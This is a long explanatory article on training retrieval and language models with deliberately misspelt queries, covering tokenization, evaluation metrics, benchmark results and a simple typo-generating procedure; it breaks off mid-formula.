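# Training retrieval and language models on noisy queries: what noise injection does for robustness to typos and other distortions

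## How models read a query, and why one typo can change the result

Noise injection is a training method for search engines and language models. Developers deliberately corrupt some training queries, for instance by swapping or dropping letters, but keep the correct passage or answer for each query unchanged. A model trained on both "sydney climate" and "sydeny climate", with the same passage marked as correct, should learn to treat the two alike. The method is a form of data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its own examples.

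People who search sometimes hit the wrong key, do not know the spelling, or speak to a device that mishears them. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) examines the last case. Misspelt queries make up a significant part of the traffic of commercial search engines, according to *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023). A query whose wording differs in any of these ways from what the user meant to enter is a distorted or noisy query, and the same query without the errors is the clean query.

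### Keyword search

Keyword search looks for passages that contain the words of the query. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a score for each word that the query and the passage share, with more weight for rare words. "Sydeny climate" is a real query from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million web passages with questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing. Unless some passage contains the same misspelling, BM25 ranks passages by "climate" alone, so the user gets passages about the climate of any place. The typo does not change how much "climate" adds to a passage's score.

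Keyword search also misses passages that express the same thing in other words, even when the query is clean. Dense retrievers address this weakness by using a neural network, called the encoder, to turn the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They then rank the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Most research on noisy queries uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as the encoder.

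### Splitting the query into tokens

BERT receives text as subword tokens rather than letters. These tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each has its own vector in a table. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains how such vocabularies are built. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and keeps merging the pair that occurs most often in a body of text until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. BERT's method, WordPiece, picks its merges by a related statistical criterion. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones in pieces. A typo gets its own entry only if it is frequent enough in that body of text, as "teh" may be in text from the web.

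BERT's tokenizer splits a query at the spaces. It then finds the longest beginning of each word that is in its vocabulary, and repeats this on the rest of the word until nothing is left. An extra letter at the end of a word therefore does little harm. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustness", which BERT splits into "robust" and "ness". The typo "robustnessd" becomes "robust", "ness" and "d", which keeps both original tokens.

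A changed letter can do much worse, even near the end of a word. In an example from Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, "nature" is a single token, while "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". In the same sentence "rathee", for "rather", turns into "rat" and "hee". The vectors for "nature" and "nat" are separate rows in the table, and nothing in the spelling ties one to the other. Newer tokenizers break words up too, each in its own way, as the swapped letters in "doctro" show in the examples from Altıntaş and colleagues:

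| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc, tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| ByT5 (works on single bytes) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

Keeping words whole instead of splitting them into subwords doesn't solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues tried it with BERT, every misspelling became the same "unknown" token. With 10% of the characters replaced by ones from neighbouring keys, BERT scored 0.65 on a sentence-similarity test with subwords and 0.41 with whole words. Part of that gap isn't due to typos, because the whole-word version also scored lower on clean text (0.69 against 0.89).

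### From tokens to a ranked list

The encoder processes a query's tokens together, so each token's representation draws on the others. It then combines these representations into one vector, usually by averaging them or by taking the output at one fixed position. A wrong token can therefore also change how the encoder represents the correct ones. In "Sy-something climate", the misspelled word changes the context for "climate", whereas BM25 would score "climate" as before. Retrievers built on large language models mostly process text from left to right and take the output at the last token (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*). Misspellings harm the results of the better ones much less than those of the older encoders.

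The passages go through the encoder in advance, and the system stores their vectors. When a query arrives, only the query needs encoding. The retriever then computes

relevance(q, d) = sim(φ(q), ψ(d)),

in the notation of the survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*. Here φ(q) is the vector of the query, ψ(d) that of the passage, and sim is often the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

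An example with invented numbers, in two dimensions instead of the usual hundreds, shows how a typo can reverse a ranking. Suppose the clean query and a passage on Sydney's climate both have the vector (0.9, 0.4), and a passage on climate zones has the vector (0.5, 0.9). The Sydney passage scores 0.97 and the climate zones passage 0.81, so the Sydney passage ranks first. If a typo moves the query to (0.4, 0.9), the scores become 0.72 and 1.01, and the climate zones passage ranks first. The passage vectors stay the same, but in a real collection a change in the query vector can change millions of scores at once.

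Many systems add a second stage, a re-ranker, which takes the query and one passage as a single text and scores them jointly. This is slow, so the re-ranker only re-sorts a short list from the first stage. It receives the same typo, and it cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2021), the conventionally trained retriever did not return the relevant passage for "sydeny climate" in its first 1,000 results.

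### Measuring the damage

Researchers score a retriever by running queries whose relevant passages are already marked. The usual measure on MS MARCO is MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank). Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none, and MRR@10 is the average over all queries. If three clean queries find their passages at ranks 1, 2 and 5, their MRR@10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.57. If a typo in each query moves the passages to ranks 2, 2 and 14, the score falls to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The drop rate, which is the percentage of the clean score lost, is 41%. Most of the loss comes from the first query, whose passage slipped one place, and the rest comes from the third, whose passage fell nine.

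nDCG@10 discounts lower ranks more gently, and it can handle several relevant passages of different quality. Each passage in the top ten earns (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1), where g is its relevance grade and i its rank. The sum, divided by the highest sum that any ordering could reach, gives a score between 0 and 1. A lone relevant passage with grade 1 at rank 3 yields 0.5, where MRR@10 would give 0.33.

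Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first k results, whatever their order. It matters most for the first stage, because later stages work only with the passages the retriever returns. Some question-answering papers instead use "recall" to mean the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. Papers report these scores either as fractions or multiplied by 100.

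In 2021, Zhuang and Zuccon put one typo into each of 6,980 MS MARCO queries. The MRR@10 of BM25, a keyword search method, fell from 0.187 to 0.120. The dense retriever's fell from 0.296 to 0.141, so it lost most of its lead over BM25. Its recall at 1,000 also fell, from 0.94 to 0.71, so for more than a quarter of the misspelt queries even a perfect re-ranker would have had no relevant passage to move up.

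### What training on clean queries leaves out

Broken words can hardly be the whole reason a typo changes the result, and what the model has learned must matter too. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, name BERT's tokenization as the root cause. TokSuite offers a partial check, on language models rather than retrievers. Its fourteen models have the same architecture, data sources and starting weights, but different tokenizers. On English questions with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, they lost 15% of their clean accuracy on average. The byte-level ByT5 model, for which a typo cannot produce strange word pieces, lost 14%. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly, although both words have tokens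 of their own. The benchmark rests on a few dozen simple questions, so small differences between models mean little.

A dense retriever learns from pairs of a query and a relevant passage. MS MARCO has about 503,000 training queries. For each one, training compares the score s⁺ of the relevant passage with the scores s⁻ of some irrelevant ones, for which the passages that belong to other queries in the same batch will do. The contrastive loss that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas use is

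loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ).

The loss is 0.13 if the relevant passage scores 3 and a single irrelevant one scores 1, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. Training adjusts the encoder in small steps to reduce the loss, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

This loss trains the model only on the queries in the training set. Zhuang and Zuccon looked through MS MARCO by hand in 2021 and found few typos; they suspect that its curators removed most of them. A retriever trained on such data has seen almost no misspelled queries like "sydeny climate", so where it places their vectors depends on what it learned from clean text. Training objectives that include noisy queries are meant to fill this gap.

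The results of Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas fit this account. Typos did the most harm in words that were rare in the training set. Their plain retriever scored an MRR@10 of 0.281 on clean MS MARCO questions and 0.151 with typos in random words. When the typos fell only in phrases that the question shared with its relevant passage, typically names, the score was 0.105. Rare words also tend to be the ones that matter most to a question's meaning, so the effects of rarity and importance are hard to separate here. The encoder can still get some information from a misspelt word, since leaving typos in the important words gave better results than deleting those words.

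### Random and adversarial perturbations

One wrong letter can do almost nothing or ruin the query, so the experimenter's choice of error matters. A random perturbation is a change drawn by chance from a fixed set of operations. Zhuang and Zuccon, for example, insert, delete or replace a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, always in one word of more than three letters. An adversarial perturbation is the change that harms the model most within a set limit. To find it, the experimenter searches the permitted versions of the query for the one with the highest value of the loss above. Without the limit, the experimenter could end up replacing the query with a different one.

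Kumar and colleagues describe this as a contrast between the average case and the worst case. They chose random noise, and when they replaced 5% of characters, BERT's score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 0.93 to 0.79.

### When a language model answers the question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever finds passages for a question, and a language model uses the question and those passages to write an answer. A typo can do harm at both steps. It can shift the query vector so that the retriever returns the wrong passages, and the language model also has to interpret the misspelt question through its own tokenizer. Sims and Foster (2025) argue in *StochasTok* that tokenization hides the letters inside words from language models, and that this causes much of the models' trouble with tasks such as counting the r's in "strawberry". The TokSuite models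 answered without retrieval, so their 15% loss comes entirely from how they read the text.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports the effect of spelling errors on a whole RAG system, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model and Contriever as the dense retriever. The errors lowered the system's accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. These figures do not show how much of the drop came from the retriever and how much from the language model.

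A RAG system can also fail on a correctly typed question when the passages it retrieves are irrelevant or false. Writers on RAG often call this noise too. Li and colleagues test the two problems separately. They vary the wording of queries in one set of experiments, and in another they plant passages designed to be retrieved, an attack known as corpus poisoning. Here, noise injection applies only to the query. The right passage is in the collection and is accurate, and the system has to find it from a distorted question.

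## Testing a system on distorted queries

Developers can turn almost any search benchmark into a test of robustness by adding a typo or other distortion to each query and leaving the passages and relevance labels unchanged. They then run the same retriever on the clean and distorted queries and compare its scores. To measure the effect of noise injection, they run the test before and after training with noise, using the same distorted queries both times.

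Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, define robustness as a limit on the gap between the two scores. A retrieval model f is δ-robust if

|R(f; D) − R(f; D*)| ≤ δ.

Here R is the average of a measure such as MRR@10, D is the original test set, D* is the altered one, and δ is the largest gap the tester will accept. A retriever that never finds a relevant passage is perfectly robust by this definition, because it scores 0 on both sets. The gap therefore means little without the score on D.

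### Working out a drop rate

Written as a formula, the drop rate is

drop rate = (clean score − distorted score) / clean score × 100%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) used 43 queries from TREC-DL-2019, a small test set for the MS MARCO passages with many labelled passages per query. When they swapped two neighbouring letters in one word of each query, the nDCG@10 of BM25 fell from 0.4795 to 0.2747. The score of a re-ranker that uses the language model T5 to re-sort BM25's first 100 results fell from 0.6997 to 0.4950.

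BM25 and the T5 re-ranker both lost about 0.205 on misspelt queries. That is a drop rate of 43% for BM25 (0.2048 / 0.4795) and 29% for the T5 re-ranker (0.2047 / 0.6997). The T5 re-ranker did slightly better on misspelt queries than BM25 did on clean ones.

Training can lower the drop rate without improving results on distorted queries. Suppose a retriever scores 0.40 on clean queries and 0.24 on distorted ones, a drop rate of 40%. If training lowers the clean score to 0.30 and leaves the distorted score at 0.24, the drop rate halves to 20%, but only because people who type correctly now get worse results. Reports on noise training should therefore give the clean score, the distorted score and the drop rate.

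Researchers compute the drop rate over the whole query set. Zhuang and Zuccon, for example, add up the losses in reciprocal rank and divide by the sum of the clean queries' scores. Averaging each query's percentage drop wouldn't work, because a query that scores 0 even when clean would require division by 0.

### Repeats and relevance labels

How much a typo hurts depends on where it occurs, so a single distorted copy of each query gives an unreliable measurement. In 2022 Zhuang and Zuccon made ten distorted copies of the MS MARCO test queries and averaged the results. They never misspelt words of one or two letters or stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). They excluded five of the 6,980 queries because those had no other words.

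On average, the typo changed two or three of BERT's tokens in 77% of the remaining queries, one token in 12%, and four or more in another 12%. MS MARCO queries have only about seven tokens. The retriever's MRR fell further when a typo changed more tokens.

Li and colleagues use five random seeds, the starting numbers for a random number generator, and each seed produces different typos. The standard deviation across the five runs measures how much the result depends on the particular typos, but not how much it depends on which queries are in the benchmark. With only 43 queries, the choice of queries can easily be the larger source of error.

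Keeping the relevance labels can also make the drop look worse than it is. Nobody has judged all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages for every query, and the usual scoring counts an unjudged passage as irrelevant, even if a changed query has brought up a relevant one. Penha and colleagues checked for this by counting the judged passages in the top ten. They found slightly more for the altered queries than for the originals, so missing labels did not explain the drops they measured.

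They also ran a useful test for two-stage systems. When both BM25 and the re-rankers received the altered query, nDCG@10 fell by about 20% on average across all kinds of alteration. When only the re-rankers received it and BM25 received the original, nDCG@10 fell by 9%. The comparison separates the re-rankers' own errors from those caused by a poor list of candidates.

### Five ways to vary a query

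Typos are only one way that two people's queries for the same information can differ. Penha and colleagues started from UQV100, a collection of queries that crowd workers wrote after reading short stories about someone's need for information. The workers wrote an average of 57.7 different queries per story. The researchers sorted pairs of these queries by what had changed between them. In 43% of the changes, the meaning had shifted, for example from a war in general to its battles in one state. They set those aside and wrote programs to imitate changes that keep the meaning. They added misspelling to these changes because UQV100's creators had already corrected the spelling.

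Penha and colleagues count synonyms as a form of paraphrase, but Li and colleagues treat them separately, which gives five variations. The examples below come from both studies, and the shares of valid queries come from Penha and colleagues' results on TREC-DL-2019.

| Variation | How the program makes it | Original | Altered | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Changes letters in one word | who is the leader of the ontario pc party | who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt | 98–100% |
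| Reordering | Swaps two words | right pelvic pain causes | causes pelvic pain right | 100% |
| Synonyms | Replaces one word, using a dictionary or word vectors | when did the apple iphone se come out | when did the apple iphone se arriving out | 37% or 63% |
| Paraphrase | Translates into another language and back, or uses a model trained to rephrase | define visceral | what is visceral | 53% or 60% |
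| Removal of stopwords | Deletes words such as "the" and "in" | where does the donkey talk in the bible | donkey talk bible | 86% |

A variation counted as valid if it kept the meaning of the original and made the intended kind of change. The annotators rejected "what is blackness energy" as a synonym version of "what is dark energy", as well as paraphrases that were identical to the original. Misspelt and reordered queries were counted as valid by rule, without anyone reading them. This rule is lenient, because a typo can turn one word into another, as when "apple" becomes "apply" in an example from Zhuang and Zuccon, and reordering can produce queries that few people would type, such as "causes pelvic pain right".

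Penha and colleagues excluded the invalid queries from their results. Misspellings did the most harm on TREC-DL-2019, lowering nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25 across seven ranking systems. Paraphrasing, including the use of synonyms, lowered it by 0.08, switching from full questions to keywords by 0.05, and reordering words by less than 0.01. The effect varied widely between queries. When "theraderm" was misspelled as "thrraderm" in a question about that product, the nDCG@10 of a BERT re-ranker fell from 1 to 0.

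All the neural systems in that study re-ranked a list from BM25, which ignores word order. On misspelt queries, BM25's first 100 results contained only a quarter of the relevant passages, so the re-rankers often had few or no relevant passages to rank. These results are therefore a poor guide to how dense retrievers would perform.

### Sixty real typos

Programs can produce any number of typos, but they pick the word and the letter at random. People presumably make more mistakes in words they find hard to spell, and some of their queries contain several mistakes. In 2022 Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found no large collection of misspelt questions for passage retrieval, so they generated their own. They took some of the misspellings from a dictionary of common ones, such as "comittee", which makes their questions somewhat closer to what users type.

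DL-Typo, which Zhuang and Zuccon published the same year, contains 60 queries that users misspelt, taken from the log of a large search engine and each paired with a corrected version. It also includes human judgements of which MS MARCO passages are relevant. Because the queries come in pairs, researchers can compute a drop rate as they do with generated typos.

Sixty queries are enough to detect a large loss but too few to distinguish between two good training methods. If a single query's relevant passage moves from rank 1 to rank 11, MRR@10 for the whole set falls by 1/60, or 0.017. If we roughly assume that the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error on the average change is about ±0.10 with 60 queries, compared with ±0.01 with the 6,980 queries of MS MARCO. A set of 60 also has only a handful of queries for each kind of error.

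DL-Typo is still useful as a check on generated tests, especially after noise training. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used the same software to generate typos for training and testing. A model may do well in such a test partly because it has learned the kinds of typos the software produces. If it also improves on real errors, that explanation becomes less likely. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses both DL-Typo and ten rounds of generated typos on MS MARCO.

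*TeleEmbedBench* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) shows the problem with testing on distorted queries that have no clean counterparts. Gajjar and Shah had a language model write 9,000 questions about telecommunications documents and program code, each with one correct passage. The model broke off 1,640 of the questions mid-sentence. Gajjar and Shah kept these as a stand-in for careless user input and compared results on the full set with results on the 7,360 complete questions.

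With the longest passages, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a retriever built on a small language model, put the correct passage first for 64.0% of the complete questions and 60.1% of the full set. The weakest encoder, a multilingual version of MPNet, did so for 27.1% and 25.1%. Gajjar and Shah conclude that retrievers built on language models are more robust to noisy queries, but the two drop rates, 6.1% and 7.4%, hardly differ. Their results table also lists Qwen3's clean accuracy as 62.7% instead of 64.0%, which would lower its drop rate to 4.1%.

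Nearly four fifths of the questions in the "noisy" set at this passage length are complete, which dilutes the effect of truncation. It follows from the 64.0% and 60.1% that Qwen3 found the correct passage for only about 46% of the truncated questions. Even this larger gap is hard to interpret, because the truncated questions concern different passages from the complete ones and may have been longer or harder to begin with. Cutting the complete questions short and comparing each with its own original would have shown how much truncation itself lowers accuracy.

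### Retrievers built on large language models

The most thorough recent test, by Li and colleagues in April 2026, covers eight dense retrievers. Contriever and BGE-M3 are older-style encoders, and BGE-M3 is about five times as large as Contriever. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers built on large language models, and they receive a short task description with each query. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed also use large language models, but their developers trained them for queries that require reasoning, such as a request for the theorem that solves a mathematical problem.

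Li and colleagues altered the queries of four datasets: MS MARCO; Natural Questions, which draws on Wikipedia; HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages; and FiQA, a set of questions about finance. For the misspelling test they changed exactly one keyword of more than three letters in each query, with an operation drawn at random from five. They ran everything with five seeds and scored it by nDCG@10, here multiplied by 100. These are the results for misspelling on MS MARCO, with the remaining score worked out from the other two figures:

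| Retriever | Parameters | Clean score | Drop rate | Score with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 40.7 | about 42% | about 24 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 38.4 | about 17% | about 32 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 43.7 | 6–12% | 38–41 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 44.9 | 6–12% | 40–42 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 46.0 | 6–12% | 40–43 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 31.4 | about 27% | about 23 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 32.3 | about 27% | about 24 |

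Contriever does better than BGE-M3 on clean queries and much worse on misspelt ones. With a typo in every query, the three general-purpose models still do about as well as Contriever does on clean queries. Size alone doesn't make a retriever robust to typos, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed lose more than BGE-M3 despite having many times its parameters. The models are closer together on Natural Questions, where Contriever again loses the most, about 24%.

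Synonyms lowered every model's performance on MS MARCO by between 22% and 27%, so a changed word did much more harm to the general-purpose models than a typo. But Penha and colleagues checked their synonym versions and rejected between 37% and 65% of them, and Li and colleagues report no such check. A retriever that returns different passages for "blackness energy" is responding correctly to a different query. Some of the drop must come from such cases, but it is unclear how much. Paraphrases lowered performance on MS MARCO by 13% to 20%. This figure may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because a "paraphrase" identical to the original query causes no drop.

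Removing stopwords did little harm on MS MARCO, where the models lost 3% to 10%. BGE-M3 was unusually sensitive to it on other datasets, losing about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA. Reordering had little effect on Contriever on Natural Questions, where it lost about 3%, while several of the retrievers built on language models lost more. Li and colleagues suggest this is because most of these models process text from left to right, so a swap changes the context of everything after it. GTE, which can use context from both sides, was about as robust to reordering as the encoders, and it was the most stable model across all five variations.

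On FiQA, the differences between models were small and the results varied more from seed to seed. Synonyms and paraphrases again tended to do more harm than typos.

#### The length of the query

Changing one word alters a larger share of a short query than of a long one. MS MARCO queries average 6.0 words and HotpotQA questions average 17.6, so one word is about a sixth of a typical MS MARCO query but about an eighteenth of a HotpotQA question, which usually has enough other words to identify the passage. Li and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for why paraphrases had an effect of 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA. Natural Questions, with 9.2 words per query, falls in between.

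The results of Penha and colleagues fit the same pattern. Misspelling lowered nDCG@10 by 0.25 on TREC-DL-2019, whose queries average 5.5 words, and by 0.08 on ANTIQUE, whose questions average 10.5. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so length may not explain the whole difference. A tester could isolate its effect by grouping the queries of a single dataset by length. Two systems with the same 10% drop rate aren't equally robust if one was tested on long questions and the other on short keyword queries.

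#### Crowded vectors

Li and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which models are fragile. For each model, they drew 100,000 random pairs of passages and computed the average cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the inner product after scaling each vector to length 1. A high average means that even unrelated passages have vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The passages' scores for a query then tend to be close, so a small shift in the query vector can change their order.

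Models with more crowded vectors lost more performance when queries were misspelled. The correlation was 0.92 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on MS MARCO and 0.75 on HotpotQA, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For synonyms it was 0.85, 0.97 and 0.71. These correlations cover only seven models, because Li and colleagues left out Contriever, whose scores also depend on vector length. With so few models, one or two outliers can produce a high correlation, and the models also differ in many other ways.

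To see whether crowding causes the fragility, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever, with 0.6 billion parameters, on MS MARCO with a penalty for passage vectors that point in similar directions. On FiQA, the penalty reduced the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139, while the clean score stayed at 35.5. But the model did not become consistently more robust to any of the five variations, though crowded vectors may still be a sign that a model is fragile.

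In a second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the same model to use context from both sides, as GTE does. This brought no consistent gain either. They point out that such a conversion may need far more training than MS MARCO allows.

### Whether large retrievers still need noise training

In both of their experiments, Li and colleagues tested released models as supplied, without training them on noisy queries. Their results therefore measure how much distorted queries still reduce the models' performance, but leave open whether noise injection would prevent that loss.

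The general-purpose models have less to gain from training on noisy queries than the old encoders did. If training removed the whole effect of typos on MS MARCO without changing the clean score, Contriever would gain about 17 points of nDCG@10, and Qwen3, Linq and GTE roughly 3 to 5. Smaller models have more room for improvement. On Natural Questions, misspelling lowered the score of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever by 17.4% and that of the 8-billion-parameter version by 10.1%. Developers who choose a small model for its speed and low cost can't assume it is as robust as the large one.

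One explanation for the large models' strength is that they have already seen many typos in web text, which Li and colleagues consider possible but unproven. ReasonEmbed's result suggests that this is not the full explanation. It uses a Qwen3 language model of the same size as the Qwen3 retriever, yet it lost about 27% on MS MARCO, where that retriever lost at most 12%. The difference probably arose in the later training for retrieval, which is the stage where noise is injected. If so, developers could also lose robustness by fine-tuning a good model on clean, specialised queries. Nobody outside the company can check what made GTE so stable, because its training details are not public.

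A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained one of these larger retrievers on noisy queries and measured the effect. The closest experiment is in *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which studies systems that match claims to existing fact-checks. Embedding models derived from large language models were more robust than small encoders to edits such as typos and dialect changes, but they were slower and needed more storage. Fine-tuning made all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used small encoder, more robust to such edits, which supports training as a remedy for small models.

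*Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on retrieval examples with added distractors, which are a different problem from misspelt queries. It does show that researchers can adapt such a model to a particular weakness with modest resources, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. The missing test would need little more than that. Researchers would fine-tune the same small model on MS MARCO twice, once with clean queries and once with typos in some of them, and compare the two versions on clean queries, generated typos and DL-Typo.

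## Generating noisy queries for training

Noise injection needs a program that turns clean training queries into distorted ones. Zhuang and Zuccon described a simple one in 2021. Several later papers, including *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) and *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, reuse its five operations.

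### Five operations on letters

Zhuang and Zuccon illustrate all five on the query "search typo":

| Operation | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | Adds a random letter | search tyapo |
| Random deletion | Removes a letter | search tpo |
| Random substitution | Replaces a letter with any other letter | search type |
| Neighbour swap | Exchanges two letters that stand side by side | search tyop |
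| Adjacent key | Replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard | search typi |

The program alters only one word per query because MS MARCO queries are short. It picks that word at random from those with more than three letters.

These operations mostly imitate typing slips. Only by chance do they produce the mistakes of people who don't know how a word is spelled. To turn "committee" into "comittee", the program has to pick deletion (a 1 in 5 chance) and then one of the two m's among the nine letters (2 in 9), which happens about 4% of the time. A dictionary of common human misspellings supplies such errors directly. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas choose at random among random letter changes, keyboard slips and such a dictionary.

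A dictionary of human errors provides misspellings only for the words it lists. For *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) collected human errors from Wikipedia's edit history and from corrected essays. When they replaced every word for which they had an error, they changed only 25% of the words in their Czech test set, 39% in the German one and 54% in the French one. Rare names are probably the least likely to have an entry. Some generators misspell unlisted words based on how they sound. *Spelling Error Correction Using a Nested RNN Model and Pseudo Training Data* (2018) describes a table of about 1,000 letter substitutions, derived from a model that converts words into phonetic symbols.

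Errors from voice search need a different method. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* converts each question to speech with Google's text-to-speech software, then transcribes the audio with a speech recogniser. This turned "reading football club" into "retting football club", for example. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original, was 21% on Natural Questions and 34% on MS MARCO. The method is slow and works only for the languages and accents that the speech software supports.

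People's queries also differ in ways that none of these programs imitate. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* tested Llama-3.1-8B on both human-written variants of questions and questions with generated spelling errors. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model's accuracy was 17.9% with the human-written variants and 23.0% with the spelling errors.

### The procedure

The whole generator fits in a few lines:

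```
for each training pair (query, passage):
    with probability 0.5:
        candidates = words in query with more than 3 letters
        if candidates is not empty:
            word = random choice from candidates
            operation = random choice from the five operations
            replace word in query with operation(word)
    train on (query, passage)
```

The last line uses the original passage whether or not the query was altered. The program makes new random choices each time a query comes up, so if training goes through the data several times, the model trains on the same query both clean and with different typos. Developers can instead generate a fixed number of corrupted versions of each query in advance. They can add a dictionary as a sixth operation.

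### How much noise to add

With these settings, half the training queries contain a typo, and each operation affects about a tenth of all training queries. Errors are less common in real queries. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (Kuznetsov and Urdiales, 2021) cites estimates of 10–15% for web search and 26% for academic search engines. *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) reports about 13% for product search, but Walmart also corrupted training queries with a probability of 50%. A high rate gives the model more examples of each type of error.

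Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also use the original question half the time. For the other half they use a version in which each word had a probability of 0.2 of being altered. If a query has n words and the program treats each independently, the probability of at least one altered word is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

One setting therefore produces very different noise on short and long queries:

| | Six words | Eighteen words |
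|---|---|---|
| At least one altered word | 74% | 98% |
| Two or more | 34% | 90% |
| Four or more | 2% | 50% |
| Average number of altered words | 1.2 | 3.6 |

These lengths are close to the averages for MS MARCO and HotpotQA. About a quarter of the supposedly corrupted six-word queries are identical to the originals. If the program doesn't replace them, only 37% of six-word training queries contain a typo, instead of half.

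Altering exactly one word has the opposite drawback, since it distorts long queries less than short ones. A fixed rate per word is more realistic if people make mistakes at a steady rate as they type. A developer who wants to corrupt the same share s of queries at every length can set the probability per word to 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n), where n is the number of words in the query that the program may alter. For s = 0.5, this gives 0.11 when n = 6 and 0.04 when n = 18. If the program alters only words with more than three letters, n is 2 for "How to wash a boat".

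A rate of 0.2 is high compared with most ordinary writing. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) used hand-corrected texts to measure error rates, and reports errors in 4.7% of words in essays by native English-speaking students, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. These figures include grammatical errors, and the texts are not search queries. In the paper's tests on generated errors, the amount of noise affected model scores far more than the mix of error types did.

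Errors are also spread unevenly across sentences. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, found that software for reading scanned pages gets many sentences almost entirely right and a few badly wrong, whereas simpler generators gave most sentences a moderate number of errors. Náplava and colleagues allow for this unevenness by drawing a separate error rate for each sentence.

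The best error rate for training may differ from the rate in real queries, so the safest way to choose it is to try several and compare them on held-out queries. In the 2018 work on sound-based errors, this method led to a rate of 5% of words, though for a spelling corrector rather than a retriever.

### Typos that make another word

The substitution in the table above turned "typo" into "type", which is also a correctly spelled word. This is sometimes harmless. If a swap turns "flights from paris" into "flights form paris", the same passage still answers the query. But if "how to wash a boat" becomes "how to wash a coat", the retriever learns to answer a question about coats with a passage about boats.

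The simplest filter rejects any altered word that appears in a dictionary. It would remove "coat", but also "form", which is a mistake people make. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *CSCD-NS*, examined posts by native Chinese speakers on the social network Weibo and found that 49.4% of the spelling errors produced another valid word. One writer typed 不在 ("not present") for 不再 ("no longer"), which sounds the same. Most people enter Chinese by typing the pronunciation and choosing from a list of suggested words, so the software tends to turn a mistake into a real word. Autocorrect on phones may have a similar effect in English. A generator that removed every valid word would leave out these errors, as well as many from speech recognition.

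Hu and colleagues use a filter that looks at the whole sentence. They compute its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and keep a corrupted sentence only if

(PPL(noisy) − PPL(original)) / PPL(original) > δ,

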